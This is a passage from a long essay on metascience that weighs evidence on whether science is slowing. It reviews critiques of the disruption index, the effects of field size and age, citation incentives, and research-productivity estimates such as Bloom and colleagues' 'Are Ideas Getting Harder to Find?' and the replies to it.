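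The two sides also describe the same remaining decline differently. With millions of papers, even a tiny trend is statistically significant, so its size matters more. A fall of 0.082 is small next to the drop of about 0.5 in the original curve for the social sciences. It sounds large next to a Nobel prize only because nearly all scores are close to zero. According to Park and colleagues, adding 0.082 to the score of a median paper would move it to the 93rd percentile. Records without references probably produced most of the original fall for papers, leaving a modest decline. The published critique, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, has a milder title than the preprint. In a statement from VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, the physicist Vincent Ginis still says that almost the entire decline disappears, but adds that this does not show that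 science is becoming more groundbreaking.

The critique took about three years to appear, and the argument has since turned to which data each side used. The Economist reports that the critics say they reconstructed Park's Web of Science dataset and that their conclusion holds there, while Funk says they did it improperly. Park's team objects that its public files lacked the identifiers needed to match individual papers. It adds that the contents of Web of Science change constantly, so a fresh download years later would almost never yield the same 22,479,429 papers. Holst's team has posted a further answer online. Curry and Waltman do not take a side and blame the closed database, since other researchers could have checked both sides if Park's team had been free to share its data.

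### Longer reference lists

Even a perfect database would not remove another problem, which is that scientists cite far more than they used to. The average article in Nature had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, according to Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. Longer lists mean more later papers that cite some source of the focal paper without citing the paper itself, so *c* grows. The formula can be rewritten as

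CD = [(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)] / (1 + *R*), where *R* = *c*/(*a* + *b*).

The part in square brackets always lies between −1 and 1, while *R* can grow without limit. Petersen and colleagues show that *R* grows in proportion to the average length of reference lists, so scores move towards zero regardless of how original the papers are.

Petersen's team tested this on the journal PNAS, which between 2011 and 2015 published both ordinary articles and a longer online format, PNAS Plus. The two kinds of article differed mainly in length, and longer reference lists went with lower scores. The team then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for these effects. They found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, and judged the overall trend too small to matter for policy. Funk and his co-authors reply that most of the decline happened before 1990, and that Petersen's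 team left out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed the most disruptive work.

A variant of the index drops *c*, leaving (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). Park's team used it to answer another of the critics' tests, in which Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's date and its numbers of references and citations. The average CD score fell in the shuffled network just as it did in the real one. Park's team replied that this was to be expected because the shuffling largely preserves *c*. On the variant, scores fell in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one.

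But longer reference lists can lower the variant's value too. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper has a 5 per cent chance of also citing each of its sources, independently. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the list lengths are those for Nature.

| References in the focal paper | Citing papers that ignore all of them | (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 24 | 29% | −0.42 |
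| 51 | 7% | −0.85 |

In this example, the paper goes from disruptive to consolidating even though nobody's habits change. Shuffling citations cannot reveal the effect, because a random reference from a literature of millions is almost never one of the focal paper's sources, however long the list is. Park's model controls for the number of references, which should remove some of the effect. But it assumes a linear effect, and the effect in the table is much steeper for short lists than for long ones, so the model may still count part of it as a change over time.

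Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, examined the patent half of the study. According to Petersen and colleagues, they found that the data left out references to patents older than the start of the dataset, so the earliest patents seem to cite very little. Missing references can raise a score, as the ten-paper example shows. If the database loses one of the focal paper's two sources, one of the two papers that cited both the focal paper and a source may seem to cite only the focal paper, and two of the three that cited only a source may drop out. The score then rises from 0.3 to (6 − 1)/8 = 0.63. With the missing references restored, the decline was much smaller, and highly disruptive patents became more common again after 2008, especially in information technology.

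### How much a hundred studies add

Park's team now puts most weight on the number of studies that agree with it. In the February 2026 inventory by Wu and colleagues, the large majority of the 105 studies report a decline. All three researchers who wrote the disputed paper are among the inventory's five authors, and their reply to Holst is one of the 105 entries. Wu and colleagues found the studies mainly by searching 1,587 works that cite four papers on the index, so researchers who distrust the measure and work without it are probably underrepresented. They included studies that found no decline and studies that reported a trend only in passing, which reduces the risk of bias from researchers publishing declines and leaving other results unpublished.

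Many of the studies that INSEAD calls independent share data. The inventory lists 20 that use Microsoft Academic Graph and seven that use SciSciNet, which was built from it, together about a quarter of the total. Park and colleagues say SciSciNet has severe quality problems. If they are right, the 27 studies can't all count as separate confirmation, though some may have filtered out the editorials and the papers without references.

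The studies that don't use citations avoid these problems. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others used the rate at which new firms displace established ones, the similarity of 4,114 car models, the features of 12,554 mobile products, recordings of Brazilian forró music, and 11,000 images of Japanese woodblock prints. All found declines. These results make it less likely that faulty reference lists explain the whole pattern. But only the patent study comes close to measuring research, and even patents are about inventions. The other studies are not evidence of whether scientists have changed paradigms.

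Disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery, in artificial intelligence papers after 2014 and in economics papers that use machine learning after 2010, which are mostly young or fast-moving areas. Longer reference lists would push scores down in every field, so these exceptions suggest that the overall decline is not purely mechanical, though the mechanical part could still be large.

### Does a high score identify a revolution?

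Kuhn would expect the papers behind a revolution to displace their sources, and prizewinning papers do score higher on average than others (0.131 against 0.040). But that difference is small on a scale from −1 to 1, and many breakthroughs have low scores. Park's team illustrated the index in 2023 with three Nobel-winning papers, two of which had negative scores. A negative score means only that more later papers cited the work together with its sources than cited it alone. One of the two was David Baltimore's 1970 report of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, which contradicted what most biologists believed about the direction in which genetic information flows. The other was a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham whose method chemists and physicists still use to calculate the properties of molecules and solids.

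The third was Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, the usual example of a disruptive work. One study contrasted its score of 0.96, in the top 1 per cent, with the 2001 human genome paper's score of −0.017, in the bottom 6 per cent. Petersen and colleagues point out that Watson and Crick cited six works and the genome consortium 452. The comparison also fits poorly with Kuhn's theory, because the double helix can reasonably count as normal science. Watson and Crick's paper may have scored highly because it was exceptionally important, even if it was not revolutionary in Kuhn's sense.

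High scores can also go to papers that changed little. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises an argument to this effect by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors in the journal Research Policy. They describe four ways to get a high score without a breakthrough:

- An author gives an old idea a new name, and later authors cite only the new version.
- A work becomes so famous that people mention it as a courtesy.
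- Authors leave out earlier work through carelessness or strategy.
- A review summarises a field so well that later authors cite it in place of the original studies.

A good review is a model of cumulative research, yet it scores like a paradigm shift under the formula. Newig and colleagues offer these as hypotheses and did not measure how common each one is. The social sciences score highest, which is odd if high scores mean revolutions. Their explanation is that social scientists often work in separate groups that share few sources, so later papers seldom cite a work's references. Citation databases also leave out many of the books that social scientists cite. In Kuhn's terms, many of these fields have no paradigm to overthrow, and their high scores reflect fragmentation.

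Revolutions are also slow, and the usual citation window is only five years. Most geologists took half a century to accept Wegener's moving continents, so a five-year count of citations would have shown almost nothing of his eventual effect. A longer window helps, but the displacement may not last, because a fashionable paper may replace its sources for a few years and then stop being cited itself. An Zeng of Beijing Normal University and colleagues tried to distinguish lasting from temporary displacement in a study of more than 11 million papers by about 206,000 scientists with careers of over forty years. They selected papers with high CD scores and measured how far later work had displaced them in turn.

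Zeng's team found that scientists become less likely to write highly disruptive papers as their careers go on, but more likely to write ones whose effect persists. *Senior scientists' disruptive results last longer* (Wang, 2026) reports that the chance of a persistently disruptive paper rises from about 1 per cent at the start of a career to 2.2 per cent after forty years. This complicates the link between youth and disruption that other studies have found. Zeng's team suggests a possible reason: senior scientists attract more citations, media attention and funding, which help keep a paper prominent. Sam Arts of KU Leuven warns that a paper's survival in the citation network is not the same as the lasting influence of its ideas.

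Funk himself is cautious about what the index captures. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, quotes him calling citation data "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", meaning ideas and knowledge.

### Fewer revolutions or more normal science?

Even if high scores do track something like revolutionary work, the average score can fall while the number of revolutions stays the same. If scientists publish 1,000 papers in a year, and 50 score 0.8 and the rest zero, the average is 0.04. If they later publish 10,000 in a year, again with 50 at 0.8 and the rest at zero, the average is 0.004. The average falls by 90 per cent only because there are more papers that score zero.

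Li and colleagues' 2025 study of 41 million papers found that the share with positive disruption scores fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers remained stable. The true number may even have risen, because lost references would add false high scores mainly to the early years, and longer reference lists would make it harder for recent papers to pass a fixed threshold.

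A constant number of highly disruptive papers can still be bad news, because far more people now do research. It resembles the pattern from which Rescher inferred his logarithmic law, and either paradigm exhaustion or the burden of knowledge could produce it. However, the falling share of papers that are highly disruptive exaggerates the decline if each scientist now publishes more papers. If the literature grows tenfold and the number of researchers fivefold, a constant number of highly disruptive papers means a 90 per cent fall per paper but an 80 per cent fall per researcher. If the extra papers come from dividing the same findings more finely, the fall per paper is no evidence about the rate of discovery.

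Kuhn's cycle also does not obviously explain a steady decline in disruption scores across the whole of science. A speciality's scores should rise during its revolution and fall as normal science resumes, but with specialities at different stages, these rises and falls would roughly cancel out. For the average to keep falling, either fewer specialities must be in revolution at any one time, or those in normal periods must publish a growing share of the papers.

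## Whether fields slow down as they age and grow

Averages for the whole of science can't show whether individual fields run out of questions. Comparing fields of different sizes and ages is a more direct test. If paradigms do become exhausted, new work should displace less earlier work in old fields than in young ones, and a new framework or method should reverse the decline. But too many papers, or rewards that discourage exploration, could also make a field look exhausted when it still has plenty of good questions.

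### Large fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. Web of Science sorts these papers into 241 subjects, such as oncology and applied physics. They compared years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many.

| Fitted value | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
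|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a paper to enter the most-cited 0.1 per cent, if it ever does | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 13% |
| Papers in the top 5 per cent for disruption | 8.8% | 0.6% |

In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The share received by the least-cited half fell from 44 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

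Chu and Evans explain this by readers' limited attention. Researchers who cannot keep up with new papers judge each one by its relation to famous work, so authors tie their papers to that work and avoid ideas that are hard to place. New ideas also compete with one another. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile if grains are added slowly, but grains added quickly cause small slides that interfere with one another. On this view, a large field may contain good ideas that nobody has time to develop, and it would do better by publishing less, which would not help if its questions had run out.

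Some of the pattern may be statistical. A paper expected to get 10 citations a year will often get 7 or 13 by chance, which reshuffles the ranking in a small field. A paper expected to get 1,000 varies by only about 3 per cent. Rankings would therefore be steadier in large fields than in small ones even if scientists behaved the same way in both. This problem does not affect the share of papers with positive disruption scores, though longer reference lists could lower that share.

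A field can also progress while its most-cited papers stay the same. Marion Bradford's 1976 paper on measuring the amount of protein in a sample has been the most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans themselves say that one could hardly call the field stagnant. Biologists kept a good tool and used it to make other discoveries.

Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact*, found that disruptive physics papers attract less attention in large fields, which adds some support for crowding.

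### Age or size

Fields usually grow as they age, so an apparent effect of size may really be an effect of age. In *Business and entrepreneurship is declining as scholarly field*, Naudé (2025) studied 68,792 papers from one field that grew by about 17 per cent a year from 1961. According to Wu and colleagues, the field's average disruption score was 36 times lower in the 2010s than in the 1960s. We cannot tell from a single field that aged and grew at the same time whether age or size was responsible.

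Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of age and size in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. After they controlled for the year and for fixed differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. In the first table, a tenfold increase goes with a rise of about 0.25, so size matters, but less than that table suggests.

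Their estimates also imply that time matters more than size. A field growing by 7 per cent a year takes 34 years to grow tenfold. Over that period, the increase in size adds 0.09 to the correlation and the passing years add about 0.20. The effect of time could come from exhaustion, or from anything else that changed over those decades, such as search engines that list highly cited papers first. Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out maturing as the cause, but they doubt that a field's first set of classic papers could be the best guide to its research for many decades.

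Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, studied age directly. They used 1.46 million articles posted to the preprint server arXiv up to 2018, whose authors had tagged them with 175 fields. For each field they calculated its share of each year's articles and fitted the curve

*G*(*t*) = (1/β) exp[−(*t* − α)/β − exp(−(*t* − α)/β)],

where *t* is the time since the field's first article, α the time of its peak and β the width of the curve. The curve rises quickly and falls slowly, and it fitted 66 of the 72 fields they tested.

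Singh and colleagues then divided each field's life into five stages. Articles averaged about two authors in the first stage and 4.5 in the last. Early authors had worked in 16.9 fields over their careers, compared with 7.9 for late authors. Disruption scores were highest in the first stage and fell steadily afterwards. This fits the idea that fields become exhausted, but early articles also had fewer arXiv papers to cite, and short reference lists raise the scores.

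The study can't show whether old fields recover. Its curve has only one peak, so the researchers left fields with more than one peak out of the 72, which excluded the kind that had declined and revived. A field's share can also fall without the field shrinking. Articles on arXiv doubled every six years, so a field whose share halved in that time still published as many papers as before.

An earlier study, *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (Chavalarias and Cointet, 2013), did find renewal when it traced the ancestry of fields through large publication databases. In the typical life cycle it describes, a field becomes more cohesive after it emerges, then renews its concepts by branching or merging with another field. This resembles Kuhn's late picture of science as a branching tree more than his account of revolutions.

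Concepts also seem to be changing more slowly within fields. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2024), whose study appears in the inventory by Wu and colleagues, found that turnover in core concepts fell by about 16 per cent between 1965 and 2016 across 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences. Papers were more disruptive where turnover was higher. Yang (2025) followed 1.4 million scientists and found that they switched topics less often over time, and that switching was associated with more disruptive work. But Kuhn expected stable concepts and settled specialists in any healthy normal science, so these findings do not show whether a field's puzzles are running out.

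### Fields that recovered

A few fields have sped up as they aged. *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024) ranked 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019 by disruptiveness. On average, newer papers ranked as less disruptive until 2014, then more disruptive while deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was taking over the field. The newest papers had only two or three years to collect citations, because Microsoft stopped updating the database the study used at the end of 2021. Van Zutphen (2023), however, found that AI papers were still becoming less disruptive in the most recent years up to 2020, and Cao and Cai (2026) found that AI patents have become less disruptive over the past two decades.

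The comparison in economics is cleaner. Another group, also listed as Wu and colleagues (2023), compared economics papers from 2001 to 2020 that used machine learning with those that did not. The machine-learning papers were more disruptive, and the gap widened after 2010. Both sets of economists had much the same journals, colleagues and pressure to publish in the same years, so crowding and rewards do not easily explain the difference. But when an economist borrows a method from computer science, later economists may never read the computer science papers that the borrower cites, and so cite only the borrower's paper. That paper then gets a high disruption score even though it displaced nothing in economics.

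Fetal surgery is the simplest exception. Vaughn and colleagues (2025) found that research in the field became more disruptive between 1975 and 2021. It is a small specialty, so neither exhaustion nor crowding should have caused much of a decline yet.

New methods may matter more for renewal than new theories. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, had a language model sort 136,831 highly cited papers into theories, methods and findings, and found that methods were more disruptive than theories. They explain that a new method can do an old one's job better, while a new theory usually joins the debate alongside its predecessors. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, similarly traced the origins of more than 350 fields to new methods and tools. That study looks only at successful fields and leaves out methods that started none, so it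 cannot show how often a new method revives research.

Kuhn counted instruments as part of a paradigm, but physicists have often adopted new instruments without changing their theories. So if a field recovers after adopting a new method, that supports the general idea that fields become exhausted, but it doesn't show that recovery requires a revolution.

### Innovation between fields

Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, argue that much of the apparent decline is a move from innovation within fields to innovation between them. They classify each citation by what else the citing paper cites:

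- It is foundational if the citing paper cites more of the later work that built on the cited paper than of the paper's own sources.
- It is extensional if the citing paper cites more of the sources than of the later work.
- It is generalizing if the citing paper cites neither.

The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, discusses an older kind of neural network together with many of its variants, so that citation is foundational. Its citation of layer normalization, a technique it uses as a component, is generalizing because the paper mentions the technique without discussing related work. Fang and Evans calculated the average share of each type of citation for tens of millions of papers.

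| Type of citation | 1950 | 1990 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 5.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Extensional | 53.6% | 76.2% | 59.6% |
| Generalizing | 40.5% | 21.4% | 38.2% |

The generalizing share fell for forty years and then rose, while reviews, software, datasets and research tools became more common. Fang and Evans found that nearly three-quarters of the citations that count as disruptive are generalizing. A high disruption score may therefore often mean that outsiders found a paper useful, not that it replaced anything.

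To check whether the growth of the literature could produce these trends, they shuffled citations much as Holst and colleagues had. Most of the shuffled networks did not reproduce the turn around 1990. One version, which kept the mix of journals, reproduced the fall and rise, but about 15 years late and with a weaker recovery. Including papers without references moves the turn to about 2010, so the arrival of the web in 1991 may not explain it.

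Their results do not rule out a slowdown within fields. The foundational share identifies Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index does, and it has not recovered from its fall, about nine-tenths of which came before 1990. Fang and Evans describe the later change as a reallocation of creative effort, but they accept that generalizing papers are seldom breakthroughs themselves. Scientists may have turned to tools and reviews because these had become more useful, or because good questions within their own fields had become scarce.

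### Rewards for citations

Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, reject the idea that science is running out of questions. They note that people have thought so before. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that the most important laws of physics had already been found, and relativity and quantum mechanics soon followed. They blame the slowdown on the use of citation counts to judge scientists, a practice that spread from the 1970s.

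In their model, an idea passes through three phases. During exploration, a few people work out what the idea is good for, mostly through failed attempts, and earn few citations. During the breakthrough phase, the idea proves useful and many researchers take it up. During incremental advance, each new paper adds less, but so many people work on the idea that papers about it still collect plenty of citations. Scientists who want citations therefore have reason to take up an idea late and keep working on it.

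One of their examples is PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA. In 1967 biologists described a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone, and in 1976 others isolated the enzyme it uses to copy its DNA at high temperatures. Neither paper attracted much attention. In the 1980s Kary Mullis thought of copying DNA by repeated heating and cooling, but heat destroyed the enzymes he used, so someone had to add more in every round. The hot-spring enzyme survived the heat, which made it possible to automate the process.

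Such stories show that obscure work can matter, but not that scientists now do less of it. The Roots of Progress' *Stagnation, scientific incentives, and funding models* similarly argues that the theory rests on anecdotes and needs more empirical tests. The timing also fits the theory poorly. Disruptiveness in physics began to fall in the 1940s, long before citation counts affected careers. In the life sciences, Bentley and colleagues (2023) found a steep fall between 1930 and 1950, scores near zero for decades after 1970, and modest growth since 2000. Lost references may exaggerate the early fall, but they would not explain the recent growth.

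Bhattacharya and Packalen's model also includes exhaustion, since every idea in it yields less as it matures. But they deny that science is short of new ideas to move on to. Citation rewards could make exhaustion worse by keeping scientists on old ideas too long. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) likewise suggest in *Academic Bubbles* that citation credit may overcrowd established fields.

### Telling the explanations apart

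All three explanations are compatible with falling disruption in older fields, an unchanging list of famous papers and slower turnover of concepts. Changes to a field's methods, workforce or funding provide better evidence for choosing among the explanations.

| Change | Exhausted questions | Crowding | Citation rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful new method arrives | Yield rises, then falls as the new questions run out | Yield rises only while few people use the method | Few try it until it becomes popular |
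| Many more people join | Yield falls as past work accumulates | Yield falls, but recovers if people leave | Newcomers mostly choose popular topics |
| Funders begin to tolerate failure | Little change | Little change if as many papers appear | More exploration, then more breakthroughs |

Workforce growth is less useful than it might seem for telling exhaustion from crowding. Exhaustion depends on all the work a field has ever done, while crowding depends on how much it publishes now. If a field's output has long grown at a steady rate, its cumulative and current output grow at the same rate, and no regression can separate their effects.

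The best test would be a field that shrank. If crowding causes the slowdown, new papers in that field should displace old ones more easily, whereas if exhaustion causes it, the field should not recover without new questions. The closest case in Chu and Evans is biochemistry and molecular biology, where the number of papers was only loosely related to the year (a correlation of 0.32). Citation patterns there still followed the field's size, which gives some support to crowding.

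The effect of new methods gives some support to the exhaustion explanation. If the rebound in AI research is real, it happened while researchers were pouring into the field, which crowding alone would not predict. A defender of crowding could say that deep learning displaced the old list of famous papers and that a new list will soon become fixed. That would look much like a new paradigm being exhausted, so the two explanations would again be hard to distinguish.

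The best evidence on incentives comes from studies of funding. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with biologists on ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health. According to Bhattacharya and Packalen, the more patient funding led to more novel work and 97 per cent more breakthrough papers. The institute chooses scientists for their promise, so part of the gap may be due to the scientists rather than the funding. Breakthrough papers here are those cited far more than others, so the result shows that patient funding helps its recipients win a larger share of attention. To find out whether it makes a whole field more productive, funders would have to change the terms for everyone in some fields and not in others.

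## What research effort buys: productivity figures and expert ratings

Citation studies measure how scientists divide their attention, which may not change when a field discovers less. Economists have tried to measure output more directly by choosing something that research improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the corn harvested from an acre, and comparing its growth rate with the number of people working to improve it.

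### Growth per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, carried out the best-known study of this kind, which they had also issued as a working paper in 2017. They start from a simple version of the idea production function:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor as the number of researchers rose. The number of researchers here is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the average earnings of male graduates. A company that spends $10 million when a graduate earns $50,000 has 200 "effective researchers", whether it spent the money on salaries or equipment. If companies hire weaker researchers as they expand, they should also pay them less, so in principle the count adjusts for talent.

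The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth of 35 per cent a year held from 1971 to 2014, while the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers, therefore fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. The average decline was 6.8 per cent a year, which halved productivity about every ten years.

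The estimated fall in semiconductor research productivity depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors made up 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8 per cent in 2010. Bloom and colleagues found an eightfold fall when they weighted each company's research spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, and a 26-fold fall when they used a broader count.

| Measure of progress | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Change per year |
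|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 | −6.8% |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12 | −6.2% |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | × 7.3 | ÷ 5.8 | −4.4% |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | × 2.0 | ÷ 3.8 | −3.3% |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 | +1.3% |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | × 9 | ÷ 5 | −3.5% |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | × 14 | ÷ 4.8 | −5.1% |
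| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | × 24 | ÷ 25 | −7.2% |
| Total factor productivity, US economy | 1930s–2000s | × 23 | ÷ 41 | −5.1% |

Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The crop figures include research on pests and weeds. If only seed research is counted, research productivity for corn fell 52-fold. The cancer and heart disease rows measure effort by the number of published clinical trials, which is a weak measure. If doctors now publish more papers from the same amount of work, the table overstates the fall. When effort is measured by all publications instead of trials, research productivity for cancer as a whole barely fell.

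Research productivity can fall quickly even in a field where ideas are not unusually hard to find. Transistor counts grew by 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, so the count doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. For the US economy, the same calculation gives about 0.3 doublings. Chip companies added researchers quickly because better chips were worth the cost, and so research productivity in chips fell quickly. In a research brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2017), Bloom and his co-authors compared ideas to oil, where new fields keep turning up but cost more to exploit.

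### Did new technologies restore productivity?

If paradigm exhaustion explains falling research productivity, productivity should recover after each paradigm shift. Chip-making looks like a good test, because manufacturers changed their methods several times between 1971 and 2014. They changed the basic type of transistor circuit twice, replaced aluminium wiring with copper in the late 1990s, and in 2011 began building transistors that stand up from the surface of the silicon. Calculated research productivity fell throughout this period.

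However, the calculation could hardly have shown a recovery. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35 per cent, so their productivity curve could rise only when research spending fell. Even five years of easier progress from copper wiring would not have raised it unless companies had cut their research. Companies also treated the doubling as a target, so they had little reason to go faster when it was easy. In the paper's 2019 online appendix, Bloom and colleagues used the industry's measured productivity growth in place of transistor counts. Research productivity still fell, by roughly 4.5 per cent a year with either of two alternative wage series, but they smoothed the growth figures, which would blur a short recovery.

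A defender of paradigm exhaustion could argue that chip-making had no paradigm shift in this period, because engineers kept printing smaller transistors on silicon and copper wiring solved a puzzle within that framework. This seems reasonable, but it makes chips evidence only of decline within a paradigm, not of recovery after a shift. Deciding afterwards that a change was a shift only if productivity recovered would also be circular.

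The figures also fit the idea that each shift takes more research than the last. Suppose that a new generation of technology arrives every ten years, multiplies the number of transistors by 32 (ten years of Moore's law), and takes twice as much research as the one before. Research productivity then halves with each generation, as it did in the real data, even though each generation is as big an improvement as the last. Productivity might start high and then fall within each generation, but the company accounts behind the study cannot show whether it does, because they do not divide research spending by technology.

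Transistor counts also cover only one technology. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that an economist in an earlier century would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes. That economist could have found research productivity falling in each and missed the invention that replaced them all.

Bloom and colleagues expected the objection that research productivity may fall within steam power, electricity and semiconductors while people keep inventing new technologies of the same importance. They answer with figures for the whole economy, where new technologies of any kind should eventually raise productivity. Research productivity fell there too, apart from a slight rise between the 1980s and 1990s, during the computer boom. New technologies have therefore not arrived fast enough, or been important enough, to offset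 the decline within old ones.

They admit that all the extra researchers might have gone into improving existing products while the number looking for entirely new ones stayed the same, in which case finding new product lines could be as easy as ever. They think this unlikely, because no growth model predicts it when the population is growing. Kuhn's account makes the possibility more plausible, since scientists trained in a paradigm learn to work on its puzzles, and a larger workforce could mean more normal science and little else. Testing this would require separate figures for the two kinds of research.

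A few of the figures show reversals. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell. For new drugs, it fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then roughly doubled to a fifth of that level by 2014. The drug figures show that a decline can reverse, but we can't tell from a count of drug approvals whether a new framework caused the reversal.

In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) looked for renewal within economics by sorting 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of articles grows, peaks and declines, while newer topics replace it and the total number of articles keeps growing. Renewal should produce this pattern, but articles are a poor measure of ideas, and the number of authors grew by 4.7 per cent a year while the number of articles grew by 3.2. Over seventy years, that cuts articles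 per author by nearly two-thirds. Aghion and his co-authors attribute some of this fall to economists publishing more in journals outside the sample.

### Percentage growth as a standard

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises output by a fixed percentage, and say that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their definition is demanding because a fixed percentage of a growing quantity is a bigger improvement every year.

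Guzey and colleagues show how much estimates of research productivity depend on whether an idea is assumed to add a fixed number of transistors or a fixed percentage. Transistor counts were growing about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, measured in transistors per year, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore rose 64,000-fold under the first assumption and fell 18-fold under the second. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

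Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and his co-authors measured progress inconsistently. In medicine, Bloom's team counted years of life gained instead of percentages, because life expectancy has risen roughly linearly. But crop yields and US total factor productivity have also risen roughly linearly since the 1950s or 1960s, and for those the team used percentages. Guzey and colleagues argue that if economists choose a measure because it makes past output look constant, the calculated productivity can only reflect the number of researchers.

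The four economists said, in a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, that ideas have no natural unit and that they chose exponential growth because rising living standards depend on it. They argued that if even straight-line growth takes exponentially more research, then exponential growth is certainly getting harder.

The choice of units matters far more for chips than for the rest, so I would not settle the dispute by choosing one side's definition. Crop yields roughly doubled, so measuring growth in bushels instead of percentages would cut the fall in research productivity for corn from about 12-fold to about sixfold. Total factor productivity that grows by 1.5 per cent a year nearly triples in seventy years, so the economy-wide fall would shrink from 41-fold to about 14-fold, and both declines would still be large.

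Total factor productivity has its own problems. It fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and Americans gained 2.6 years of life expectancy. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. The measure also leaves out most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia, which replaced encyclopedias that people paid for. Averaging over decades reduces the effect of recessions but does not correct for the missing value of free products.

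Guzey and colleagues also looked for assumptions that would remove the decline in chip research productivity. They halved the estimated eightfold fall by assuming that semiconductor research now serves twice as many uses, divided it by four for talent lost to software companies, and halved it again for companies that had grown old and bureaucratic. With these adjustments, research productivity doubles. They do not believe this result, and agree that chip progress almost certainly takes more researchers than it used to. The exercise is better evidence that the size of the fall is uncertain than that there was no fall.

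### Patents per dollar

Growth can also slow because good ideas have less effect on the economy. Asterisk gives the example of a seed company that keeps breeding better seeds while farmers stop buying them. Yields would stagnate, and the method of Bloom and his co-authors would count this as a failure of research.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the two steps separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records covering nearly all private employers since 1977, and found four things.

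- Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for inflation, rose by about half between the late 1970s and the 2010s.
- In the late 1970s, a company that raised its R&D by 10 per cent could expect about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the 2010s, it could expect 4.8 per cent.
- After accounting for research spending, the number of patents per company clearly declined in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.
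- Companies whose patent holdings grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the most recent years.

Patents predict about 27 per cent of the sales growth of patenting companies between 1977 and 2017. Average growth fell for other reasons, which affected companies with few new patents as much as those with many. Factors other than patents and employment added to growth in most periods until 2007 and subtracted from it afterwards.

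Listed companies' patents per R&D dollar, by contrast, ended the period lower than they began, which is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity fell in most listed companies. But listed companies' share of US patents also fell, from 63 to 55 per cent, so they are an increasingly incomplete sample.

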